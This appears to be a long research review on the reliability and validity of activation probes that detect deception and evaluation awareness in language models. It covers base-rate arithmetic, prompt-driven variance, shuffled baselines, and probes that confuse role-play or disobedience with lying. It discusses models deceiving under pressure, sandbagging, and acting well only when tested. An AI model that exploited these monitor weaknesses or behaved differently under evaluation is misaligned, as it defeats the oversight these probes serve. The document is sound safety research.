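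If 1% of items are fake, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is correct in only about 48% of its alarms. Now take a deception probe with 56.8% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. If 1% of 10,000 responses are deceptive, the probe flags about 57 of the 100 deceptive responses and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so 22% of its alarms are correct. If only one response in a thousand is deceptive, about 3% are correct.

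A stricter threshold may not make alarms more reliable. An alarm multiplies the odds of deception by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Taking AgentDecept's figures at face value, that ratio is 28 at the 2% threshold but only 19 at the 1% threshold, because recall falls by a larger proportion than the false-positive rate. If 1% of runs are deceptive, the stricter threshold therefore lowers the chance that an alarm is right from 22% to 16%. Seven runs out of 37 are too few to be sure which threshold has the higher ratio, but they don't support the idea that a stricter threshold always makes alarms more reliable.

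The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how often the model deceives. Zhang and colleagues put models under pressure, and their judge found deception in 24.8% of the runs it could decide for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. If the probe had a recall of 56.8% and a false-positive rate of 2% per run for every model, about 90% of alarms would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33% for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 5, with no deceptive runs among 472, nearly every alarm would be false.

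## An evaluation-awareness score that changes with the prompt

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test. Researchers have therefore tried to measure evaluation awareness from activations and to find out whether larger models have more of it. The errors that matter most when comparing models differ from those that produce false alarms.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed the method that later studies copied. They built their preferred probe for Llama-3.3-70B from multiple-choice questions about whether the model knew it was being evaluated. The probe's direction was the average activation at the answer that acknowledged a test minus the average at the other answer. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from deployment, the probe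 had an AUROC of 0.816 at its best layer.

Two later studies applied this method to many models and reached opposite conclusions about how scores change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size, with a correlation of +0.60 between score and the logarithm of size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. Across all 11 models, the published scores correlate with log size at about −0.55.

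Noël examined whether correlations like these describe the models or the prompts that researchers used to build the probes.

### Thirty-six contrast prompts

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation, such as a benchmark, a certification or a monitored trial, and six that describe deployment, such as a private chat or a coding tool. Noël then paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gave 36 contrast prompts. The task text inside the framings was byte-for-byte identical, so any difference between the 36 directions had to come from the framings.

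Noël scored each direction on the same 400 items that the earlier studies used. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. The main estimates come from four models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Noël used ten models from four families to compare directions, and later repeated the scoring on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

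Three of the 36 contrast prompts show how much the scores can change. All three use the same evaluation framing, a trial monitored by an oversight team.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
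| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they happened to choose the agent framing, and that it shrinks if they chose the private chat. Across all 36 contrast prompts, the correlation ranges from −0.99 to +0.94 and is positive for 21 prompts and negative for 15.

Four models are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so that range could be due to chance. If scores were normally distributed and unrelated to size, a correlation from four models would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, and thirty-six such correlations would cover about the same range.

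Noël therefore checked whether each prompt's slope, the rate at which its scores rise or fall with model size, was reproducible. Noël split the 400 items in half and fitted the slopes separately on each half. The two sets of 36 slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.874 for the full set of items. So the slopes are mostly not noise from the choice of items. But both halves use the same four models, so this check doesn't test whether a prompt would give the same slope on four new models of the same sizes.

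The directions also depend heavily on the prompt. Their cosine similarities of 0.9995 within a contrast prompt and 0.3749 across prompts correspond to angles of about 2° and 68°. About 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all 36 prompts, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% is specific to the deployment framing.

The near-perfect agreement within a prompt is partly a result of the design. Each framing is a long paragraph that stays the same from item to item, and a direction built from a single item already has a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. Manek used question pairs whose wording changes from pair to pair, and the corresponding cosine is only 0.138. The choice of items in a contrast set can therefore matter a great deal when their wording varies.

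### Interaction and noise

Classical test theory puts everything except the true score into one error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides that error among the facets of the measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) defines the object of measurement as whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In Noël's study, the models are the object of measurement, and contrast prompts and test items are facets.

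The analysis then estimates a variance component for each source. The variance between models is the signal. The variance between prompts arises because some prompts give higher scores for every model. The prompt-by-model component, or interaction, is the variance that remains because a prompt can raise some models' scores more than others.

In the table, the 7B model averages 17.8 percentage points of AUROC over the three prompts, the production-service prompt averages 17.6 over the four models, and the overall average is 18.8. If the model and the prompt each shifted the score by a fixed amount, the 7B model would score 17.8 + 17.6 − 18.8 = 16.6 under that prompt. It scores 13.0, and the difference of −3.6 points is specific to this combination of model and prompt.

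Doing the same for all 12 scores, and allowing for the averages having come from the same data, gives a variance of 15.6 for these gaps. Even if the models were all alike, their averages over three prompts would then have a variance of 15.6/3 = 5.2. The four models' actual averages have a variance of only 1.9, so the estimated variance between models is 1.9 − 5.2 = −3.3. Since a variance can't be negative, the sensible estimate is zero. *GeneralizIT* (Smith, Kline and Kline, 2024) gives the general version of this subtraction for designs with more facets.

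These three prompts are an extreme case, because Noël chose them for their contrasting slopes. Across all 36 prompts, the variance component for models is positive but accounts for just 0.8% of the total.

A table with one score per cell can't separate an interaction from noise, so Noël divided the items into four blocks. If the 7B model scores low under the production-service prompt in all four blocks, the cause is an interaction, but if it scores low in only one, the cause is probably noise. Adding items will average out noise but not an interaction. The prompt-by-model component was 13.4 times as large as the item-by-model component.

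The rankings show the same thing without any variance components. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For the 36 rankings of the four models, W is 0.066. In simulations with the same design where the models did differ, the median W was 0.740.

### Prompts as a random facet

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the prompts represent a larger set. Psychologists who study language debated this issue in the 1970s. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) introduce it in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* with the example of a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 56 meals but uses only seven cats. The 56 meals provide less information than 56 independent observations would, and the same applies to 100 responses from ten scenarios.

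Herbert Clark pointed out in 1973 that words and sentences have peculiarities of their own, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about language has to treat them as a sample. According to Barr and colleagues, this changed standard practice in the field, and researchers came to expect a result to hold across materials as well as participants. Other fields were slower to change. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that analyses still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account. A probe study with one contrast prompt has a sample of one prompt, however many test items it has.

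A facet is random if its levels stand for others that the researcher might have used, and fixed if the claim concerns only those levels. Treating a facet as fixed raises reliability because its interaction with the object of measurement no longer counts as error. In Kishore's simulated example, where three AI models rate pieces of writing, treating the three as fixed raises the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to ratings by those three models. Likewise, someone could treat a contrast prompt as fixed and report how well "monitored trial versus private chat" separates the items in each model. That result would be more reliable, but few people want a result limited to one wording, because claims about evaluation awareness are meant to hold for other wordings too.

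### Reliability with more prompts or more items

Generalizability theory has two reliability coefficients. The generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², is for ranking models. It counts as error only what can change their order, so a prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount does no harm. For k contrast prompts and n blocks of items, it is

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mp)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

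where σ²(m) is the variance between models, σ²(mp) the prompt-by-model component, σ²(mi) the item-by-model component, and σ²(res) the rest.

The dependability coefficient, Φ, applies to claims that depend on absolute levels, such as a claim that a model's score is 0.3 or a comparison between models that two teams tested with different prompts. Its denominator also includes the shifts that affect all models, so Φ can't exceed Eρ². For a study with one contrast prompt, Noël estimates Eρ² at 0.018 and Φ at 0.014, while researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

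Noël's coefficients imply approximate sizes for the components. If the variance between models is 1 unit, the prompt-by-model component is about 46, the item-by-model component about 3.4 and the residual about 33. With one prompt and all four blocks of items, the formula gives

1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4/4 + 33/4) = 1/56.1 = 0.018

Using unlimited items would remove the last two terms but leave the 46, so the coefficient would rise only to 1/47, or 0.021. Using unlimited prompts would remove the 46 and the residual, and the coefficient would approach 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.541.

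The limit of 0.541 comes from having only 400 items. More items would help, but only after the researcher had averaged over many prompts. With these components, a study with 4,000 items would still need nearly 300 prompts to reach 0.80. It is very hard to rank models that differ as little as these four seem to.

Noël also gives a much more practical figure of about nine prompts, but it rests on the generous assumption that the real differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest. Manek's scores for the same four Qwen2.5 models span 0.102, whereas the averages over Noël's 36 prompts span 0.023. For nine prompts and 400 items to give a coefficient of 0.80, the variance between models would have to be about 27 times the measured value.

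This assumption is somewhat circular, because the published spread comes from a single contrast set and includes whatever prompt-by-model interaction that set produced. If the coefficient for one prompt is really 0.018, nearly all of the spread is error. OLMo-2 provides better support for a figure of this size, since its measured components lead to an estimate of ten prompts without a spread borrowed from elsewhere. Nine or ten prompts is probably a reasonable minimum for models that differ clearly, but far too few for models that barely differ.

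Reusing framings also reduces the benefit of adding prompts. The 36 contrast prompts contain only six evaluation framings, each used six times, so they provide less information than 36 unrelated prompts. The coefficient for the full design is 0.629 when the analysis ignores this reuse, but 0.257 when it accounts for how the framings are crossed. Noël estimates that a study would need 56 evaluation framings when the two kinds of framing are kept separate.

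### Unstated implementation choices

Two teams using the same prompts and models can get different scores because published descriptions of the method omit several details: which layers count towards the maximum, whether the average over tokens includes blank tokens and the start-of-text marker, whether long prompts are cut short, and how the prompt file encodes line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description. Differences between versions accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component in that analysis.

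Line breaks can affect results because they change how the text splits into tokens. During Noël's project, a file conversion altered the line breaks and reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues found a related problem when they ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with three chat templates, the formats that mark who is speaking. The default template gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than the other two, which they attributed to the developers having optimised the default.

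A version of the pipeline that raises every model's score equally won't affect a ranking within one study, but it will distort any comparison with scores from another paper. The versions also differ in how well they separate models. In a partly overlapping set of nine, the between-model coefficient ranged from 0.048 to 0.477 across versions. Unlike the choice of prompt, this source of error is easy to fix within a study. A team can publish its code and use one pipeline throughout, although that doesn't ensure the pipeline is a good one.

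### Directions with shuffled labels

Even a reliable score would need a baseline. An AUROC of 0.5 is the wrong one here, because the method takes the largest distance from 0.5 over 24 to 36 layers, and even a meaningless direction will be some distance from 0.5 in at least one layer.

Noël measured this baseline with the contrast set that Manek released. Each question provides two activations, one for each answer, and the direction is the difference between them, averaged over the questions. Randomly reversing the signs of these differences removes the distinction between acknowledging a test and denying one, while keeping the same questions, model and layers. Noël did this 200 times for each of the four Qwen2.5 models. The released code contained two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which had produced the published results, so Noël ran the test on each model once with each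 format.

The shuffled directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Their average was higher than the published score in two of the eight cases, both for the 7B model (0.220 and 0.203, compared with a published score of 0.190). For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the shuffled average of 0.148 under one format, but barely above the average of 0.206 under the other. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average under both formats. One model's was under the first format, and two other models' were under the second.

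Shuffled directions do this well partly because the evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment items are real requests from users. The activations for the two kinds of item differ in many ways, so even an arbitrary direction will pick up some of the difference. In Noël's models, an arbitrary direction had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer, before any selection of the best one.

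Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored 0.816, against 0.517 for a baseline of random directions. But they chose the probe's layer because it did best on the scoring set, and then tested the random directions only at that layer. Choosing the best of the 80 layers for the random directions too would have raised the baseline, though probably not to 0.816.

For seven models, Noël subtracted the shuffled baseline from each score and divided the result by the baseline's standard deviation. This raised Eρ² for a single prompt from 0.123 to 0.484. But among the four Qwen2.5 models, two of the corrected averages were negative. The correction made the ranking of models more reliable but no more valid, because the corrected score partly measured how far their directions scored below the shuffled baseline.

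### The published claims after reanalysis

Noël could apply only one correction to Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation of +0.60: subtracting the advantage of picking the best layer, which lowered it to +0.56. Nobody has yet run the shuffled-label test for this study, because it requires the original contrast data and new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.85, even if we treat related models as independent.

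Two of the released score files also appear to have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others. The files as released reproduce the published figure, but swapping the rows and columns back changes the sign of the relationship with size. Noël takes no position on which version the team intended and has contacted them. Until the team settles this, saying that the result "survived" somewhat overstates the evidence.

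Manek's main claim was about where in the network the signal is strongest. In Qwen2.5, the best layer was near the end of the network for the 1.5B and 3B models, at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97, and near the start for the 14B and 32B models, at 0.02 and 0.03. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the items can change which one scores highest. Noël concludes that the data can't establish a shift in depth. That conclusion seems right for intermediate cases such as the 7B model, at 0.56. The jump from 0.97 to 0.02 is larger than the worst-case movement, so it may be real, although two nearly equal peaks in the same network could also produce it.

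The score for Qwen2.5-7B is not identified either, since it was below the shuffled baseline under both formats. Manek rejected a smooth increase with size partly because this model's AUROC of 0.690 was the lowest in the family.

Noël attributes the disagreement about the sign to the choice of prompt, since 36 prompts on four models produced both signs. This is the weakest part of the reanalysis, because both studies describe building their directions from Nguyen and colleagues' 203 question pairs, and both used the same test items. A difference in contrast prompts therefore can't explain why they disagree. They tested different generations of models and may have implemented the method differently, and either could be the reason. The 36 prompts do show that it isn't safe to generalise the sign from one contrast set.

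Chaudhary and colleagues had also left Qwen out of their main analysis because its scores followed an unusual pattern and its training data reportedly contained benchmark questions. Contamination is a property of the model, so it should raise the smaller models' scores regardless of the contrast prompt. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under only 18 of the 36 prompts. This makes the unusual scores poor evidence of contamination, though it doesn't rule contamination out.

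### Four models and 36 designed prompts

The most quoted numbers in Noël's study come from four models, so there are three degrees of freedom for estimating how much models differ. The study reports its variance components without intervals, but a rough interval can be calculated. Averaged over the full design, the models' scores have a reliability of 0.257, so about a quarter of the variance among the four averages reflects real differences between models. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. At the upper end, the real variance between models would be about 50 times Noël's estimate, and the coefficient for one prompt would be just under 0.5. At the lower end, both would be zero.

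So the data are compatible with anything from 0 to almost 0.5, and reporting 0.018 implies far too much precision. The practical conclusion is more secure, because even 0.5 is well below the level needed to rank models. Kishore's simulation shows how common this problem is. With three models, the estimated variance in their severity as raters was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

Results from other model families support the same conclusion, but Eρ² varies widely between families. For one prompt and one block of items, it was 0.012 on Qwen2.5, 0.053 to 0.067 on Qwen3 depending on the chat format, and 0.263 on OLMo-2. The model accounted for 13.1% of the variance on OLMo-2, compared with 0.8% on Qwen2.5. The effect of size was also more consistent across prompts on Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The correlation between size and score was positive for 67% of prompts on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo-2.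 Larger models in those two families may tend to score higher, but testing with a single prompt would show the opposite trend between a sixth and a third of the time.

Changing the sample can also make reliability look much better. When Noël added the SmolLM2 family to an analysis across families, the coefficient for comparing families with one prompt rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. All the SmolLM2 models have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the effect of family was mixed with the effect of size. Noël rightly declined to report 0.640 as the study's reliability.

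Another objection is that one person made up all 36 prompts. A deliberately varied set will produce more prompt variance than a set of near-paraphrases, and nobody has sampled the prompts researchers would actually write. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 prompts, but that range covers about 96% of all possible correlations, so almost any published result would have fallen within it.

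Independent studies provide better evidence that the problem isn't limited to this design. Nguyen and colleagues built probes for a single model from six different training sets. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, a wider range than that of Manek's scores across the four Qwen2.5 models. This shows that contrast sets shift scores, but not that they reorder models.

Evidence of reordering comes from a method that doesn't use activations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. Questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another, so they chose the best questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts for the selection. This suits claims about what a model can recognise under favourable conditions, where a bad question shouldn't count against it.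 Averaging across questions is more suitable for claims about which model shows more awareness across ordinary wordings.

Prompt effects aren't always this large. *Knowledge without Wisdom* applied generalizability theory to language model outputs under three prompting strategies and found that the prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources. Researchers have to measure the prompt's effect for each instrument, and it appears to be large for evaluation-awareness probes. How much of the variance among deception probes also comes from the prompt is a separate empirical question.

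### A poor estimator of something that may exist

Noël presents the study as an audit of an estimator, and it provides almost no evidence about whether models represent being tested. A model could have a clear internal representation of evaluation that most of the 36 directions fail to capture, or that each of them mixes with other features of its framing, such as the presence of an observer. The 27% of variance that the directions share could reflect such a representation, or something else that all the evaluation framings happen to mention.

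Training a probe on better data can change the result even when the model stays the same. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When ordinary requests were rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on evaluations and ordinary requests in both benchmark and chat formats, did so for only 7.2%. The activations evidently contained information that the first probe did not isolate. That information may still not be awareness of a test, because the conversational "evaluation" examples all came from one dialogue dataset, which the second probe could have learned to recognise.

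Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. They then intervened on four models by pushing their activations along the direction while the models wrote. This raised a judge model's rating of how openly the text showed awareness of a test by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

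So the direction can affect what a model writes about being tested. But without intervention, a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer. Because Heidari and colleagues used only one contrast between a user and an evaluator, their scores can't be used to compare how aware the six models are of being tested.

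## Whether deception probes measure one trait

A deception probe's performance depends heavily on its contrast prompt. When Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes, the prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer accounted for 2.7%, the set of training facts for 2.5% and the choice of response tokens for 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt accounted for 71.0%.

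These shares partly reflect how widely each factor varied. The team wrote 57 pairs of prompts, some about honesty in general and others about specific acts such as faking a source, but compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. The choice of layer can matter far more than its 2.7% share indicates. In *The Geometry of Lies*, one probe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40 on the same dataset and model.

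Natarajan and colleagues take the prompt's large share as a sign that probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the facts. That doesn't follow, because these probes may only register which instruction preceded the response.

The prompt's share could be measurement error or a real difference. If every prompt is meant to capture the same trait, disagreement between the resulting probes is error, and researchers should average over prompts or look for the best one. If the prompts capture several traits, such as concealing and fabricating, an average would mix measurements of different things. The 70.6% figure isn't enough to tell which is true, because the type of deception wasn't among the four factors. A prompt that produces a poor probe for every type of deception adds to the prompt's share just as much as one that produces a good probe for a single type.

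Retesting probes on new items would settle whether they measure the same trait. Suppose probe A has an AUROC of 0.80 on outright lies and 0.60 on concealment, while probe B has 0.70 on both. If A again does better than B on lies and worse on concealment, the two probes differ in what they detect. If the pattern disappears, it was noise, and if A does better on both types, it is the better probe overall.

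### Picking the best probe afterwards

Natarajan and colleagues found that the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. A single universal probe, which they chose using separate responses, averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032 over the default probe. They also trained 16 probes on prompts for particular types of deception, from white lies to forgery. When they used whichever of these did best on each dataset, the average was 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

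The larger gain is inflated because the same responses were used both to choose the best probe and to score it. The sandbagging dataset, in which the model deliberately underperforms, has 74 honest and 127 deceptive responses. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.6 there, each measured AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.04. The highest of 16 independent results is on average about 1.8 standard errors too high, so the best probe would seem 0.07 better than it is. The inflation is smaller in practice because the probes all score the same responses, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.03, compared with a reported gain of 0.139 on this dataset. Averaging over ten datasets doesn't remove the inflation, because picking the highest score inflates the result on every dataset.

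The comparison is also somewhat biased against the universal probe. The team chose it using 150 responses from three datasets, but the specialised probes later gained most on three other datasets.

The team tested whether the best probes had won by chance. They split each dataset in half at random, picked the best of the 16 probes on one half and ranked all of them on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of splits, against 6.25% expected by chance, and was in the top three in 67%. The rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69, which suggests they are mostly not due to chance, but the correlation varies a lot between datasets. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697 on lies about well-known facts under pressure, looks reliable because the same probe won in nine of ten splits. The second largest, from 0.565 to 0.727, may be largely due to chance, since the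 correlation between halves on that dataset was only 0.20. The team reported ranks for this test but not AUROCs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.108 gain would remain on fresh responses.

Fresh responses from the same dataset also share its quirks. If all the concealment items have a corporate setting, a probe that detects corporate settings will do best on both halves. The team's synthetic validation is a harder test. For each of the 16 types, they generated a new dataset by instructing the model to deceive in that way or to refrain, using different wording from the training prompts. The probe for the matching type ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 datasets. About three would be expected by chance, and eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. The matching probe was fixed in advance, so the result is not inflated by selecting the best probe afterward.

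This is decent evidence that some probes are specialised, but it is far from enough to show that the 16 probes measure 16 separate traits. The matched probes reached 0.999 on evasion, 0.993 on hoaxes and 0.989 on forgery, but so many other probes also did well on these datasets that Natarajan and colleagues suspect a shared signal of deceptive intent. The 16 probes fell into four groups based on their scores. Six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave nearly interchangeable scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Only the probe for counterfeit sources gave scores unlike those of any other probe.

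Instructions to deceive produced both the training data and the synthetic test data, so the shared signal could also be a response to such instructions. To tell whether the signal comes from a shared trait or a shared method, researchers need to vary both.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect its scores. A study that measures only one trait or uses only one method can't separate these effects, so they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

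The table below uses invented data to do this for two traits, lying and role-playing. Each trait has two probes. One comes from a contrast prompt and scores the response itself. The other scores the model's answer to a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie?" or "Were you playing a character?". All four probes score the same transcripts, in which lying and role-playing occur independently.

| Pair of scores | What they share | Correlation if traits dominate | Correlation if methods dominate |
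|---|---|---|---|
| Lying by contrast prompt, lying by follow-up | Trait | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Role-playing by contrast prompt, role-playing by follow-up | Trait | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Lying and role-playing, both by contrast prompt | Method | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Lying and role-playing, both by follow-up | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Lying by contrast prompt, role-playing by follow-up | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Role-playing by contrast prompt, lying by follow-up | Neither | 0.10 | 0.12 |

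When scores mainly reflect the trait, lying scores from two different methods agree with each other (convergent validity), and they agree more with each other than either does with a role-playing score (discriminant validity). When scores mainly reflect the method, a lying probe correlates more with a role-playing probe of the same type than with the other lying probe. A researcher who used only contrast prompts might never notice this, because two lying probes with slightly different wordings could correlate at 0.9. That correlation would be evidence of reliability, but validity requires agreement between very different methods.

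Campbell and Fiske found that in much of the psychology of their time, scores depended more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The word-association test had a low reliability of 0.38, but correcting for unreliability in both measures raises the 0.12 correlation only to about 0.22.

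AI benchmarks can have the same problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations for a weak correlation between two methods: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or there is no single trait to measure. The correlation alone can't distinguish between them. They also point out that whether something counts as method or trait depends on the purpose of the test. A tendency to agree with every question biases an anxiety questionnaire, but someone studying agreeableness might want to measure it. Likewise, sensitivity to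 role-play is a flaw in a lie detector but necessary in a role-play detector.

Researchers with a single probe can run a simpler version of the test by checking whether the probe predicts the trait it is meant to measure better than it predicts a neighbouring one. A lie detector that flags fiction as readily as lies would fail this test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops the idea into a formal hypothesis test.

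Studies of probes often vary the topic but keep the same method. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on lies about geography, science or history, had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two subjects. As the paper acknowledges, the lies all followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this perfect transfer is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

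### Role-play and disobedience

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the earlier comparison of lie-detector designs, also tested whether the detectors can tell lying from role-play. Von Klinski, Bürger and colleagues had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept 8,916 responses in which the assistant was right and the character wrong, and scored them with eight published probes and a version of one that they adapted for chat.

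Most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only role-play would have scored perfectly. The team therefore placed both true and false answers after the character prompt. They also built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

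| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo's contrast-prompt probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
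| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The team's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers had the same character prompt, two of these probes usually gave the true answer a higher deception score than the false one. Both were trained on examples in which the prompt revealed the label, which suggests a shared-method problem, but that can't be the whole explanation. The probes in the first two rows were trained on almost the same data, except that one set of instructions used "dishonest" where the other used "untruthful", yet they scored 0.438 and 0.824. These two probes differ mainly in how the direction was fitted.

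Whether a low score in the third column is a failure depends on which trait the probe is meant to detect. The team counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a flat-earther character lies by definition. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user can be misled whatever the model's motive. Under Smith and colleagues' definition of strategic deception, a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be deceiving anyone. A low score for the character's false answer could therefore be reasonable for a probe of strategic deception, but that definition gives no good reason for the true answer to score higher.

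The arithmetic test is harder to explain away. Putting 13 in the wrong brackets isn't deceptive under any ordinary definition, but all the published probes except one scored such answers as more deceptive than wrong answers in the right brackets. The exception was the probe that came from the question "Are you being deceptive?" It scored 0.956 on this test but only 0.196 on the original role-play responses, so it is not a better lie detector. Much of what these probes detect seems to be disobedience.

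The new probe did well because its training data included cases where the model was told to give wrong answers, so it could not both obey and tell the truth. This shows that a linear probe can separate obedience from truth, but not that the new probe is free of other confounds. Campbell and Fiske point out that a measure can be shown to differ from particular other traits but never from all of them. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the arithmetic test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so something those tests didn't check for must have caused the low score.

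### Knowing the answer and denying it

A speaker who lies about their own knowledge knows the answer and claims not to. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate direction for each of these two parts. The team built the persona direction by having a model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor or someone who feigns ignorance, and honest ones, such as a fact checker, then taking the difference in mean activation between them. They built the knowledge direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, following every question with the same scripted reply, "I do not know the answer" or a close variant. Both sets of questions got identical replies, so the direction can't depend on the replies' wording.

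The main test used questions about hazardous topics that the model had been shown to know, and most of the model's lies were denials of knowledge. A direction built only from roles that deny or admit knowledge detected these denials whether or not they were honest. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

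The team then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The main persona directions had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.72 on Llama-3.3-70B. These scores are within the range of 1,000 random directions, which reached 0.733 even after the top 2.5% were discarded. The knowledge direction scored 0.793, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.85. It also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

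Two directions that both rank lies well across a benchmark can respond to different things. Even the knowledge direction may not measure knowledge. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction could be tracking a feature of the questions that correlates with knowing the answer. An ordinary supervised probe at the same layer did about as well, at 0.779.

One of the team's directions subtracts blunt roles, such as a critic, from sycophantic ones, such as a yes-man. None of these roles is designed to deceive. Yet with the hazardous-knowledge dataset left out, this direction ranked lies at least as well as the main deception direction, with an average AUROC of 0.936 against 0.917. Some overlap is expected because flattery and lying are related, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the later stages of training make a model's representation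 of sycophantic lying less similar to those of other kinds of falsehood. The shared method is therefore at least as plausible an explanation, since both directions came from role-play on the same 30 questions about workplace advice.

### A harmful model with nothing to hide

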